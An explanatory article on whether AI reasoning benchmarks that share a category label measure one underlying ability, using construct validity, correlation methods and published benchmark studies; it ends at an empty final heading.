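# Do AI reasoning benchmarks of the same category measure one underlying ability?

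## What benchmarks, categories and abilities are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Many benchmarks test language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers group benchmarks under labels such as mathematics, commonsense and coding, and readers often take a high score on one mathematics benchmark as a sign that a model is good at mathematics in general. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care about the general ability. For someone who wants a model to file taxes or price insurance, a score on a set of school problems is useful only if it reflects an ability that other mathematical tasks also require. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of people, and AI researchers now borrow the methods psychologists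 developed in the 1950s.

### Items and scores

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. In a typical item from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The model has to work out how many cookies each person gets. Beth bakes 96 cookies, so the answer is 6. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K with about 8,500 such problems, all written by people, with about 1,000 of them set aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Scoring compares only the final number with the correct one, so a model that reaches 6 by faulty reasoning gets full credit.

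HellaSwag is a multiple-choice benchmark of common sense. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces, and the model has to pick the most likely continuation from four. In the correct one, he holds up a razor and begins to shave; in one of the wrong ones, he is eating food on a ladder. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took the openings and correct endings from video captions and how-to articles. A language model produced the wrong endings, and the team kept those that another model had trouble telling from real ones. Guessing gives 25%, people scored 95.6%, and the best model the team tested scored 47.3%.

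*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can repair real code. Its 2,294 items come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. One item comes from Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model receives such a report along with the program's code and must write a change to the code. The scorer then runs the project's own tests, and the item counts as solved only if all of them pass. One model, SWE-Llama, found the right function in Sphinx but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, so its change failed a test with the setting off.

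The score on all three benchmarks is the percentage of items a model gets right, so it doesn't show which ones. When Jimenez and colleagues gave models the files that needed changing, Claude 2 and SWE-Llama solved similar numbers of items (110 and 91), but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the items that SWE-Llama solved.

### Who assigns categories, and on what grounds

The people who build a benchmark usually give it its first category label. No institution is responsible for sorting benchmarks into categories. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. The category label names that phenomenon. For GSM8K, the task is answering school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical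 reasoning.

People who collect many benchmarks then add their own labels. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large comparison of models, lists GSM8K as a test of mathematical reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) sorted 56 benchmarks into categories, using HELM's category where it had one. For the rest, they took a short phrase about each benchmark's purpose from the paper that introduced it and grouped similar phrases. For example, they put a benchmark whose paper mentioned "safety discrimination capabilities" and another whose paper mentioned a "content safety dataset" into a category named safety detection.

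These are sensible ways to sort benchmarks, but they rest on what the items look like and what they were meant to test, neither of which is evidence about why one model scores higher than another. The cookie problem also requires knowing that a dozen is twelve. Cobbe and colleagues compare GSM8K with a commonsense benchmark for its use of background knowledge, and with a reading benchmark because much of the difficulty lies in interpreting the question. If most models could do the arithmetic and differed mainly in how well they read, GSM8K would rank them by reading ability.

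A label can also cover very different work. HumanEval and SWE-bench are both coding benchmarks. HumanEval, the older of the two, consists mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code will solve. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, and a model has to find the few relevant ones before it can fix anything.

Psychologists call the error of assuming that things with the same name are the same thing the jingle fallacy. The jangle fallacy is the reverse error of assuming that two names refer to different things when they refer to one. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the jingle fallacy to Edward Thorndike in 1904. It credits Truman Kelley with describing the jangle fallacy in 1927, using "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example. The paper attributes both errors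 to a loose link between a theory and how researchers put it into practice in a study.

HellaSwag came out of a suspected case of the jingle fallacy. Its predecessor, SWAG, had the same label, commonsense inference, and the same four-way format. The model BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG after training on its items. Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested BERT on the four endings alone, without the opening of each item, and it still scored 74.8%. Most of the time, it could pick out the human-written ending without knowing what situation the ending belonged to. A BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Part of that drop occurred because the team had chosen HellaSwag's wrong endings to be hard for BERT, and even a BERT trained on HellaSwag itself scored only about 47%. The remaining gap of 12 points between the SWAG-trained and HellaSwag-trained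 models is still large for two benchmarks that share a label, a format and some source material.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

The ability that a benchmark is meant to measure is a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The same definition works for AI if "people" is replaced with "models". Researchers cannot observe a model's mathematical ability directly, so they infer it from the model's right and wrong answers.

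Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish it from two simpler kinds of validity. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts a chosen outcome. For example, a firm could check whether SWE-bench scores predict how many faults a model repairs in the firm's own software, without needing to explain why. Content validity means that the test items are a fair sample of a defined set, such as all school word problems with two to eight steps. Construct validity becomes the issue when no single criterion or set of items fully captures the quality being measured, as with "mathematical reasoning" or "commonsense".

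Cronbach and Meehl argued that to show a test measures a construct, an investigator has to derive predictions from that claim and check them. They called the laws that connect a construct with other constructs and with observations a nomological network, and held that a construct has meaning only through its place in such a network. One prediction is that two tests of the same construct will correlate, meaning that people who do well on one will tend to do well on the other. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If the correlation is low, the investigator cannot tell from that result alone whether the fault lies in test A, test B, or the idea that there was one construct to measure. Any low correlation between two commonsense benchmarks is ambiguous in the same way.

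Other evidence about what a test measures comes from watching how people arrive at their answers. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of mathematical competence on which many errors turn out to come from misreading the question, so a low score doesn't necessarily show poor mathematical competence. The effects of coaching are also evidence. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their test scores, the test can still be said to measure intellectual functioning, but the case for that is weaker if only the scores rise.

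They also insisted that validity comes in degrees, and showed how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the two tests have in common, which is 16%. So at least 16% of what the creativity test reliably measures is something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that is creativity, so the true share would be between 36% and 84%.

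A test must first be reliable. Reliability is the share of the differences between scores that is not measurement noise. A researcher could split GSM8K's test items at random into two halves and check whether the models that do well on one half also do well on the other. High agreement would show that the benchmark measures something consistently, but not what it measures, because a test that mostly detects whether models misread questions can also give consistent scores.

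### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, so a score depends partly on the ability being tested and partly on how the test presents its items and collects the answers. To separate the two, an investigator has to measure more than one trait by more than one method and tabulate all the correlations.

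An invented example with two abilities and two answer formats needs four benchmarks. Imagine that a researcher runs a few dozen models on all four and gets these correlations:

| | Mathematics, multiple choice | Commonsense, multiple choice | Mathematics, free response | Commonsense, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Commonsense, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.88) | | |
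| Mathematics, free response | **0.75** | 0.40 | (0.91) | |
| Commonsense, free response | 0.38 | **0.70** | 0.48 | (0.86) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities. The bold values, 0.75 and 0.70, are each the correlation between two benchmarks that test the same ability in different formats. These correlations must be high for the benchmarks to have convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same construct correlate strongly with one another.

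Discriminant validity requires that measures of different constructs correlate less strongly than measures of the same one. In the table this means that the bold values must exceed 0.40 and 0.38, where both the ability and the format differ. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, and then found that published tests often failed it. The bold values should also exceed 0.50 and 0.48, where the ability differs and the format is the same. That is harder to satisfy. (They added a condition on the pattern of relations among traits, which has no content until there are at least three.)

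The invented table passes, but it still contains an effect of format. Multiple-choice mathematics correlates 0.50 with multiple-choice commonsense and only 0.38 with free-response commonsense. If the two commonsense benchmarks are about equally reliable, the extra 0.12 comes from the shared format. Some models may be better than others at spotting an oddly worded wrong option, as BERT was on SWAG, and that skill would help them on multiple-choice benchmarks in any subject.

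If instead the two benchmarks in each format correlated at about 0.80, and the two benchmarks of each ability at only 0.45, a model's score in multiple-choice mathematics would predict its score in multiple-choice commonsense better than its score in free-response mathematics. A researcher who ran only the two mathematics benchmarks would see the 0.45 correlation and might report moderate agreement, but could not know that format mattered more than mathematics did.

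Campbell and Fiske reprint a table of correlations between four tests, which covered mechanical facts and electrical facts, each in verbal and pictorial form. The two verbal tests correlated 0.63 and the two pictorial tests 0.64. The two mechanical tests correlated 0.61 and the two electrical tests 0.51, so tests that shared a form correlated slightly more strongly than tests that shared a subject. Tests that differed in both still correlated 0.49 and 0.45. One analyst, Philip Vernon, attributed 61% of the systematic differences in scores to a general factor common to all four tests, and about 12% to subject matter. Campbell and Fiske held that nobody could interpret that general factor from these data. It might be a real competence that mechanical and electrical knowledge share, perhaps from experience in workshops. It might equally come from the multiple-choice format of all four tests,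 or from differences in how hard people tried.

AI benchmarks rarely fill such a table. GSM8K calls for free responses and HellaSwag is multiple choice, so they differ in both format and subject, and either difference could explain a low correlation between them. There is also no mathematics benchmark of established validity to check the others against. Desai and colleagues therefore compare the average correlation across all pairs of benchmarks within a category with the average across pairs from different categories. For a subset of their benchmarks, they also test whether format has an effect, and find that sharing a scoring method predicts correlation better than sharing a category does.

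Their comparison separates two questions that a single correlation cannot: whether benchmarks in a category correlate with one another, and whether they correlate more strongly with one another than with benchmarks in other categories. Suppose that mathematics benchmarks correlate 0.8 among themselves and also 0.8 with commonsense benchmarks. Any mathematics benchmark could then replace another for ranking models, but the correlations would give no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, and treating "mathematics" and "commonsense" as different abilities could be a case of the jangle fallacy. If the correlations were instead 0.3 and 0.1, the mathematics benchmarks would have something in common that they don't share with the commonsense benchmarks, but a model's score on one mathematics benchmark would be a poor predictor of its score on another.

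## How the correlation between two benchmarks is measured, and how to read it

Researchers calculate each correlation in a table like Campbell and Fiske's from two columns of scores, one for each benchmark, with a row for every model. They do this in three main ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same scores.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Take six invented models and two invented mathematics benchmarks, one made of school problems and one of harder competition problems:

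| Model | School score | Competition score | School rank | Competition rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 62 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 92 | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 96 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 98 | 72 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation, r, uses the scores themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a model's two scores, x̄ and ȳ are the averages on the two benchmarks (78 and 28), and Σ means the sum over all the models. Model A is 38 points below average on school problems and 23 below on competition problems, so its product is −38 × −23 = 874. Model D is 14 points above average on school problems and 10 below on competition problems, so its product is −140. The six products add up to 2,224, which is the top of the formula. The bottom adjusts for how widely the scores spread. The squared distances from the average add up to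 2,624 for school problems and 3,318 for competition problems, and the square root of their product is about 2,951. So r is 2,224 / 2,951, or 0.75.

The Spearman correlation, ρ, is a Pearson correlation calculated on the ranks. When there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same answer:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only C and D change places, by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

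Kendall's correlation, τ, is calculated from pairs of models. Six models make 15 pairs. The two benchmarks rank the models in the same order in 14 pairs and in opposite orders in one, C and D, so τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Without ties, the share of pairs ranked in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.50 means that the benchmarks rank three pairs out of four in the same order.

Pearson gives the lowest figure here because the school benchmark is too easy for the best models. D, E and F are within 6 points of one another on school problems but spread over 54 points on competition problems. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and they follow a curve instead when the best models' school scores bunch near the maximum. If the school problems had been harder and the models had scored 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 on them, in the same order, r would be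 0.97, while ρ and τ would not change. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles benchmark results, uses Spearman correlations for this reason.

When scores are not close to a benchmark's maximum, Pearson's r is usually higher than Kendall's τ. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using results up to January 2024, and found a gap of about 0.2. In their linear fit, a τ of 0.70 corresponds to an r of 0.81. Some earlier researchers had used the same threshold, 0.8, for both score and rank correlations. Instead of a fixed threshold, Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a benchmark's correlation with a reference to other benchmarks' correlations with that reference. They count a benchmark as agreeing with the reference unless its correlation is more than one standard deviation below the average.

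### Small samples

A correlation over a few models is a rough estimate of what a larger set would give. For a Pearson correlation, the usual way to express the uncertainty is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). An r of 0.75 over 11 models becomes a z of 0.97 with a standard error of 0.35. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.93. At the lower end the benchmarks would have little in common, and at the upper end they would be close to interchangeable. With 50 models the interval would be 0.60 to 0.85. For the six invented models it runs from −0.16 to 0.97. (The method assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, and is only an approximation for Spearman.)

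Samples this small are common. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.64 between its tests of how well models judge their own answers and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. The paper draws no conclusion from this figure because it is based on only eight models and has an interval from −0.11 to 0.93. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses 15 models and puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. With an error that large, a correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction would not be surprising between two unrelated measures.

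In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks and calculated each benchmark's average Kendall correlation with the others in its category. They call an average above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, their 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.85, which includes low, moderate and high values.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. Perlitz and colleagues got Kendall correlations from about 0.65 to 0.99 between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation, depending on the models they chose. They advise using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range available, though ten is a low minimum given how wide the interval is for 11 models.

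### Models from the same family

The formula for the interval also assumes that the models are independent of one another. Developers usually release models in families, whose members differ in size but share much of their training data and methods. If one member is unusually good at competition problems, the others probably are too.

Qian and colleagues describe their 11 models as coming from four families, but nine are Qwen models or descend from one. Three are sizes of Qwen2.5, three are sizes of Qwen3, and three are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own model R1. The other two are both versions of Llama 3.1. If the 11 models provide only as much information as six unrelated models would, the interval around 0.75 is the one for six models, which includes zero.

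Desai and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole families. Their 53 models belong to 31 families. They draw families at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the correlations using all the models in those families, and repeat this many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It is wider than it would be if they drew models individually, because all the models in a family with an unusual profile are included or left out together. The method needs a fair number of families, since four allow only 35 different draws.

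### Noise

Scores contain noise from at least two sources. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on another run. The questions are also only a sample of those the benchmark could have included.

Noise lowers correlations in a predictable way. It widens the spread of scores, which makes the bottom of the Pearson formula larger. It adds nothing on average to the top, as long as the noise in one benchmark is unrelated to the noise in the other. The result is

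observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks. Dividing by the square root undoes the effect. If two benchmarks correlate 0.56 and have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the square root is 0.75 and the corrected correlation is 0.56/0.75, which is also about 0.75. The formula sets a limit as well. Two benchmarks with these reliabilities that measured exactly the same ability would still correlate only about 0.75.

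The amount of noise varies by benchmark. *Business Arena* (2026), in which models act in a simulated marketplace, gave each model ten runs and found a reliability of 0.63 for a single run. Averaging k runs raises a reliability R to kR/[1 + (k − 1)R], so two runs would give 0.77 and ten would give 0.94. But all the runs used the same simulated world, and the models might rank differently in another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, repeated runs agreed perfectly because the models' settings removed all randomness, so the agreement does not show how the models would do on new questions.

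AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that Qian and colleagues include, has only 30 questions. Three of the 11 models tie at five correct answers, and a model of that ability would often get one or two more or fewer right on another 30 questions. The Kendall correlation between AIME and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is 0.65, whereas the correlation between MATH-500 and AMC, another competition, is 0.88. Chance may explain some of that difference, but it can't explain all the disagreement between AIME and MATH-500. The largest DeepSeek model and the middle-sized Qwen2.5 model score within a point of each other on MATH-500, yet one solved 16 AIME questions and the other solved 4.

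The correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation. Over 11 models, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.87. Dividing both ends by 0.75 gives −0.08 to 1.16, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction also fails when the two measures share their noise. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicts how much its accuracy on that question changes when irrelevant text comes first. The correlation was 0.66 when they estimated both quantities from the same runs and 0.21 when they used separate runs. Shared questions can inflate the correlation between two benchmarks in the same way.

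Some apparent noise comes from how researchers run a benchmark. Desai and colleagues' comparison shared three models and 14 benchmarks with HELM's. HELM shows models a few worked examples before each question, but Desai and colleagues showed none. On four of the benchmarks, their rankings of the three models had an average correlation of only 0.25 with HELM's. They suspected that models were giving correct answers in a form the scorer did not recognise, and dropped those four. The average correlation on the other ten was 0.74. Neither average is precise, because a Spearman correlation over three models without ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

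### Ceilings and narrow ranges

Rank correlations only partly solve the problem of ceilings. They can handle a curved relationship between two sets of scores, but they can't recover an order that the scores no longer show. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that would score 97% in the long run is typically off by about 0.8 points because of which questions it gets. If a dozen strong models all score between 96% and 98%, much of their order is due to chance, and their ranking will correlate poorly with any other measure.

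In Qian and colleagues' results, the best three models on MATH-500 are less than 4 points apart on that benchmark but 18 points apart on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems. Desai and colleagues screened for small gaps before calculating any correlations, and removed four benchmarks on which the best model beat the median one by less than 5% of the possible range.

A narrow range of models lowers the correlation, much as a ceiling does. Suppose two benchmarks correlate 0.90 over models of every strength, with the scores scattered evenly around a straight line. If a researcher keeps only models of similar strength, so that their scores on one benchmark spread half as widely, the correlation drops to about 0.72. At a quarter of the original spread, it is 0.46. The correlation drops even though the benchmarks are the same, because the differences between models are smaller compared with the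 scatter.

Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern in real scores. Sets of models with neighbouring ranks gave lower correlations than random sets of the same size, and the gap was widest for the smallest sets. They recommend reporting agreement separately for broad and narrow ranges, because a correlation that mostly reflects the distance between strong and weak models is little help to a buyer choosing among the top few.

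The dates of the models matter for the same reason. Epoch AI contrasts two benchmarks in its collection: METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, and Fiction.liveBench, which tests comprehension of long stories. The Time Horizons results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. The Fiction.liveBench results cover only models released since December 2024, so their ranking can more easily differ from one benchmark to another.

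### Partial correlation

Testing a wide range of models can also produce a correlation between benchmarks that share no particular ability. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores in mathematics and geography can correlate just because both rise with size. A partial correlation estimates how strongly the scores would still correlate among models of the same size.

A researcher first fits a line that predicts each model's mathematics score from its size, and records how far the model's score is above or below the line. The researcher then does the same for geography and correlates the two sets of differences, called residuals. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses this method, but controls for performance on familiar data instead of size, to test whether models that improve on one unfamiliar dataset also improve on another. *Signatures of Steerability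 in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a rank version, which converts the values to ranks before fitting the lines.

With one control variable, a formula gives the same result directly from three correlations:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)]

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. Suppose that both benchmarks correlate 0.9 with size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so if the benchmarks correlate 0.81 the partial correlation is 0. If they correlate 0.90, it is 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. A fairly small difference between two high correlations can therefore separate benchmarks that share nothing beyond size from benchmarks that share a good deal.

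The result depends on how well the control variable captures what it stands for. Researchers usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, but a model's strength also depends on the amount and quality of its training data. Suppose two benchmarks correlate 0.81, entirely because each correlates 0.9 with the overall scale of training. If parameter counts correlate 0.8 with that scale, and are related to the scores only through it, they would correlate 0.72 with each benchmark. Controlling for them would leave a partial correlation of 0.61, while controlling for scale itself would leave 0.

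Some researchers control for general ability instead of size. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compares a new test with public benchmarks and controls for an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark scores. Over 24 models, the new test correlated 0.83 with METR's measure, and 0.74 after controlling for the index. Its partial correlations with Balrog and WeirdML, which correlate 0.85 and 0.95 with the index, were only 0.07 and 0.30. The 0.74 has an interval of 0.39 to 0.87. It is also the largest positive partial correlation among the benchmarks with enough models to check, and the largest of many estimates is usually somewhat too high.

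Controlling for general ability removes part of what a benchmark measures, so the remaining correlation has a different meaning. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers 45 models that process both images and text. The average correlation between its tasks is 0.66, but it falls to 0.09 after controlling for each model's average score on the other tasks. The paper concludes that performances on the tasks are largely independent. That is true of what remains after this control, but the 0.66 correlation is still useful for predicting how a model will do on a new task. Tasks in the same family keep a partial correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for tasks in different families. This is some evidence of narrower abilities, although there are only seven same-family pairs.

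### MATH and MuSR

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the correlation between two benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, changes sign depending on which models are included. MATH consists of competition math problems, and MuSR of puzzles set in long stories, such as murder mysteries. The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the Spearman correlation is about +0.50. Across 188 models for which more detailed scores were public, it is −0.64, with a 95% interval of −0.71 to −0.54.

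Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size and call it a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. On their account, models of similar size that do better on MATH tend to do worse on MuSR. Pooling all sizes hides this because large models score higher than small ones on both benchmarks.

Their own partial correlations don't fit that explanation well:

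| Models | Spearman correlation | With size controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 188 selected models | −0.635 | −0.625 |
| Full leaderboard | about +0.50 | +0.32 |

The bottom right figure covers the 3,502 models whose size was available. Controlling for size weakens the correlation in the full leaderboard but leaves it positive, so size accounts for some of the correlation but probably isn't hiding a negative one. Sha and Zhao also report a positive correlation in all seven subgroups of the full leaderboard that they checked, some of which they formed by size. Among the 188 models, the negative correlation barely changes when size is controlled for, so an unusual mix of sizes accounts for almost none of it.

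The remaining explanation is something about the 188 models themselves. Sha and Zhao suggest selection or differences in training style, and note that the set over-represents well-known models. Selection alone can have a large effect. Suppose scores on two benchmarks follow bell curves and correlate +0.50 over 4,576 models, and a researcher keeps the 188 with the highest combined scores. The correlation within that group is about −0.44, because a model that is mediocre on one benchmark gets in only by being excellent on the other. Nobody chose the 188 this way, but if well-known models tend to be strong ones, a milder version of the same effect is likely.

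Training style is also a plausible explanation. Some developers may have concentrated on mathematics at the expense of reading long stories, which could create a real trade-off. Sha and Zhao advise people choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect one, based on a correlation of −0.68 among 111 of the selected models. The positive correlations elsewhere on the leaderboard make that advice doubtful. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that showing cause and effect would take controlled experiments that give otherwise identical models different amounts of mathematical training.

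### What a high or a low correlation can mean

Two benchmarks that measure exactly the same ability will correlate 0.60 if each has a reliability of 0.6. Two perfectly reliable benchmarks will also correlate about 0.60 if each correlates 0.77 with model size and they have nothing else in common. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by the correlation alone, so they need further tests.

| Why a correlation may be high | What would single out this explanation |
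|---|---|
| Both benchmarks need the same specific ability | The pair correlates more strongly than either does with other subjects in the same format, and training models in that ability improves both scores |
| Both depend on a general factor | Benchmarks in unrelated subjects correlate just as strongly, and a factor analysis of many benchmarks finds nothing extra linking the pair |
| Both use the same format | The correlation drops when the same questions appear in a different format |
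| They share questions | A search finds duplicates or close copies, and the correlation drops without them |
| The models vary widely in strength | The correlation drops among similar models, or after controlling for size |

The specific ability and the general factor are hard to separate, since both are real properties of the models and both make scores rise together. The obvious way to try is to test discriminant validity by comparing the pair with benchmarks in other subjects. But even a correlation confined to mathematics would not prove a single mathematical ability. As Sha and Zhao observe, two questions may test different capabilities that today's models happen to have together. If every developer trains models on both algebra and geometry, the models will improve at both together, and the correlation will last only as long as developers keep doing so.

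| Why a correlation may be low | What would single out this explanation |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks measure different abilities | The correlation stays low between reliable scores over a wide range of models, and each benchmark predicts different outside tasks |
| The scores are noisy | Repeated runs or random halves of a benchmark disagree, and more runs or questions raise the correlation |
| Models are near the ceiling | Scores bunch at the top, and harder questions of the same kind restore the correlation |
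| Some models have seen the questions | Those models do much worse on newly written questions of the same kind |
| One benchmark is invalid | An audit finds wrong answer keys, faulty scoring or shortcuts, and repairing them raises the correlation |

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data, can greatly change a correlation computed from a small sample of models. Suppose that model B in the invented example had trained on the competition questions and scored 90 instead of 8. It would move from fifth place to first, and the Spearman correlation over the six models would fall from 0.94 to 0.37. Contamination can also raise a correlation if the same models trained on the questions in both benchmarks.

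A low correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that either benchmark is faulty. Desai and colleagues note that two reasoning benchmarks may rest on different but equally defensible ideas of what reasoning is. They also mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. It is useful whether or not the signs correlate. Someone could similarly combine algebra and geometry benchmarks that barely correlate into a mathematics score, but a user who needed a model for geometry would have to look at the geometry score.

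## Correlations within and between categories

Campbell and Fiske required measures of the same ability to agree more than measures of different abilities. This is easy to check with a large enough table of benchmark scores. In the broadest tables so far, correlations within categories are only slightly higher than correlations between them, or no higher, though some evidence suggests that mathematics is an exception.

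### Same category against different category

Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks in its collection by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median Spearman correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (One sentence on Epoch AI's page swaps the two medians, but the rest of the page and the newsletter match the order given here. The page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and the newsletter gives 15.) If scores follow bell curves, two benchmarks that correlate 0.79 rank about 80% of pairs of models in the same order, and two that correlate 0.68 do so for about 75%. Knowing that two benchmarks share a category therefore helps only a little in predicting whether they will rank two models in the same order.

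The data behind these medians are thin. Developers and testers rarely run a model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI accepted any set of benchmarks in which each pair had at least five models in common. A correlation of 0.79 over five models has a 95% interval of about −0.31 to 0.98. The median of a hundred or so correlations varies much less than any one of them, but Epoch AI gives no interval for the gap of 0.11 between the medians. Release dates could also distort the gap, because it depends partly on which categories contain the benchmarks with results from many years of models. If Epoch AI counted pairs within "other" as same-category pairs, they probably lowered the first median, since "other" is not a single ability.

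Epoch AI takes the general agreement as support for its single index of capabilities. The benchmarks' correlations with that index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but high correlations are expected because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues avoided the gaps in the data by running all 53 models themselves. The models range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. The team started with 17 capability benchmarks in four categories (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 safety benchmarks in seven, then removed the eight with bunched or unreliable scores, which left 48. They took the average Spearman correlation between capability benchmarks in the same category and subtracted the average for those in different categories. When they left out summarisation, which did stand apart, the difference was zero to two decimal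 places. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks as strongly as the benchmarks within each category correlated with one another.

The difference was −0.01 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.00 among the 26 released later, so old, weak models don't explain the result. The method can distinguish some categories. Benchmarks of refusal, which reward a model for turning down harmful requests, had an average correlation of −0.42 with benchmarks of over-refusal, which reward it for answering harmless ones. A separate test on individual answers also failed to distinguish reasoning from knowledge.

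The reasoning category is very broad, however. It includes GSM8K and MATH, but also HellaSwag, logic questions from law school admission tests, and a task in which the model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. Because the category combines mathematics and commonsense, the result can't show whether those two differ. The study also measured mathematics rather poorly, since it used only 30 questions from MATH and told models to reply with only the final answer, so many of them couldn't write out their working. Epoch AI's narrower categories may partly explain why it found a gap and Desai and colleagues did not.

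Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. This could hide a real difference between the correlations within categories and those between them if some categories depended on general ability more than others. It would be harmless if general ability affected every benchmark equally, because both sets of correlations would rise by the same amount.

A separate reasoning ability can exist even if benchmarks correlate no more within categories than between them. Consider an invented example with eight reasoning and five knowledge benchmarks, the numbers that the study kept. Each reasoning benchmark correlates 0.70 with general ability, and each knowledge benchmark 0.95. A specific reasoning ability adds 0.10 to the correlation between any two reasoning benchmarks, which is then 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.10, or 0.59. Two knowledge benchmarks correlate 0.90,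 and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark 0.67. The average over all pairs within categories is also 0.67, so the comparison shows no difference. But if a researcher controlled for general ability, the reasoning benchmarks would still correlate 0.20 with one another and 0 with the knowledge benchmarks. The zero difference that Desai and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that the labels are of little use for predicting which benchmarks will agree, but weaker evidence that no separate reasoning ability exists.

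### Scoring format and doubtful labels

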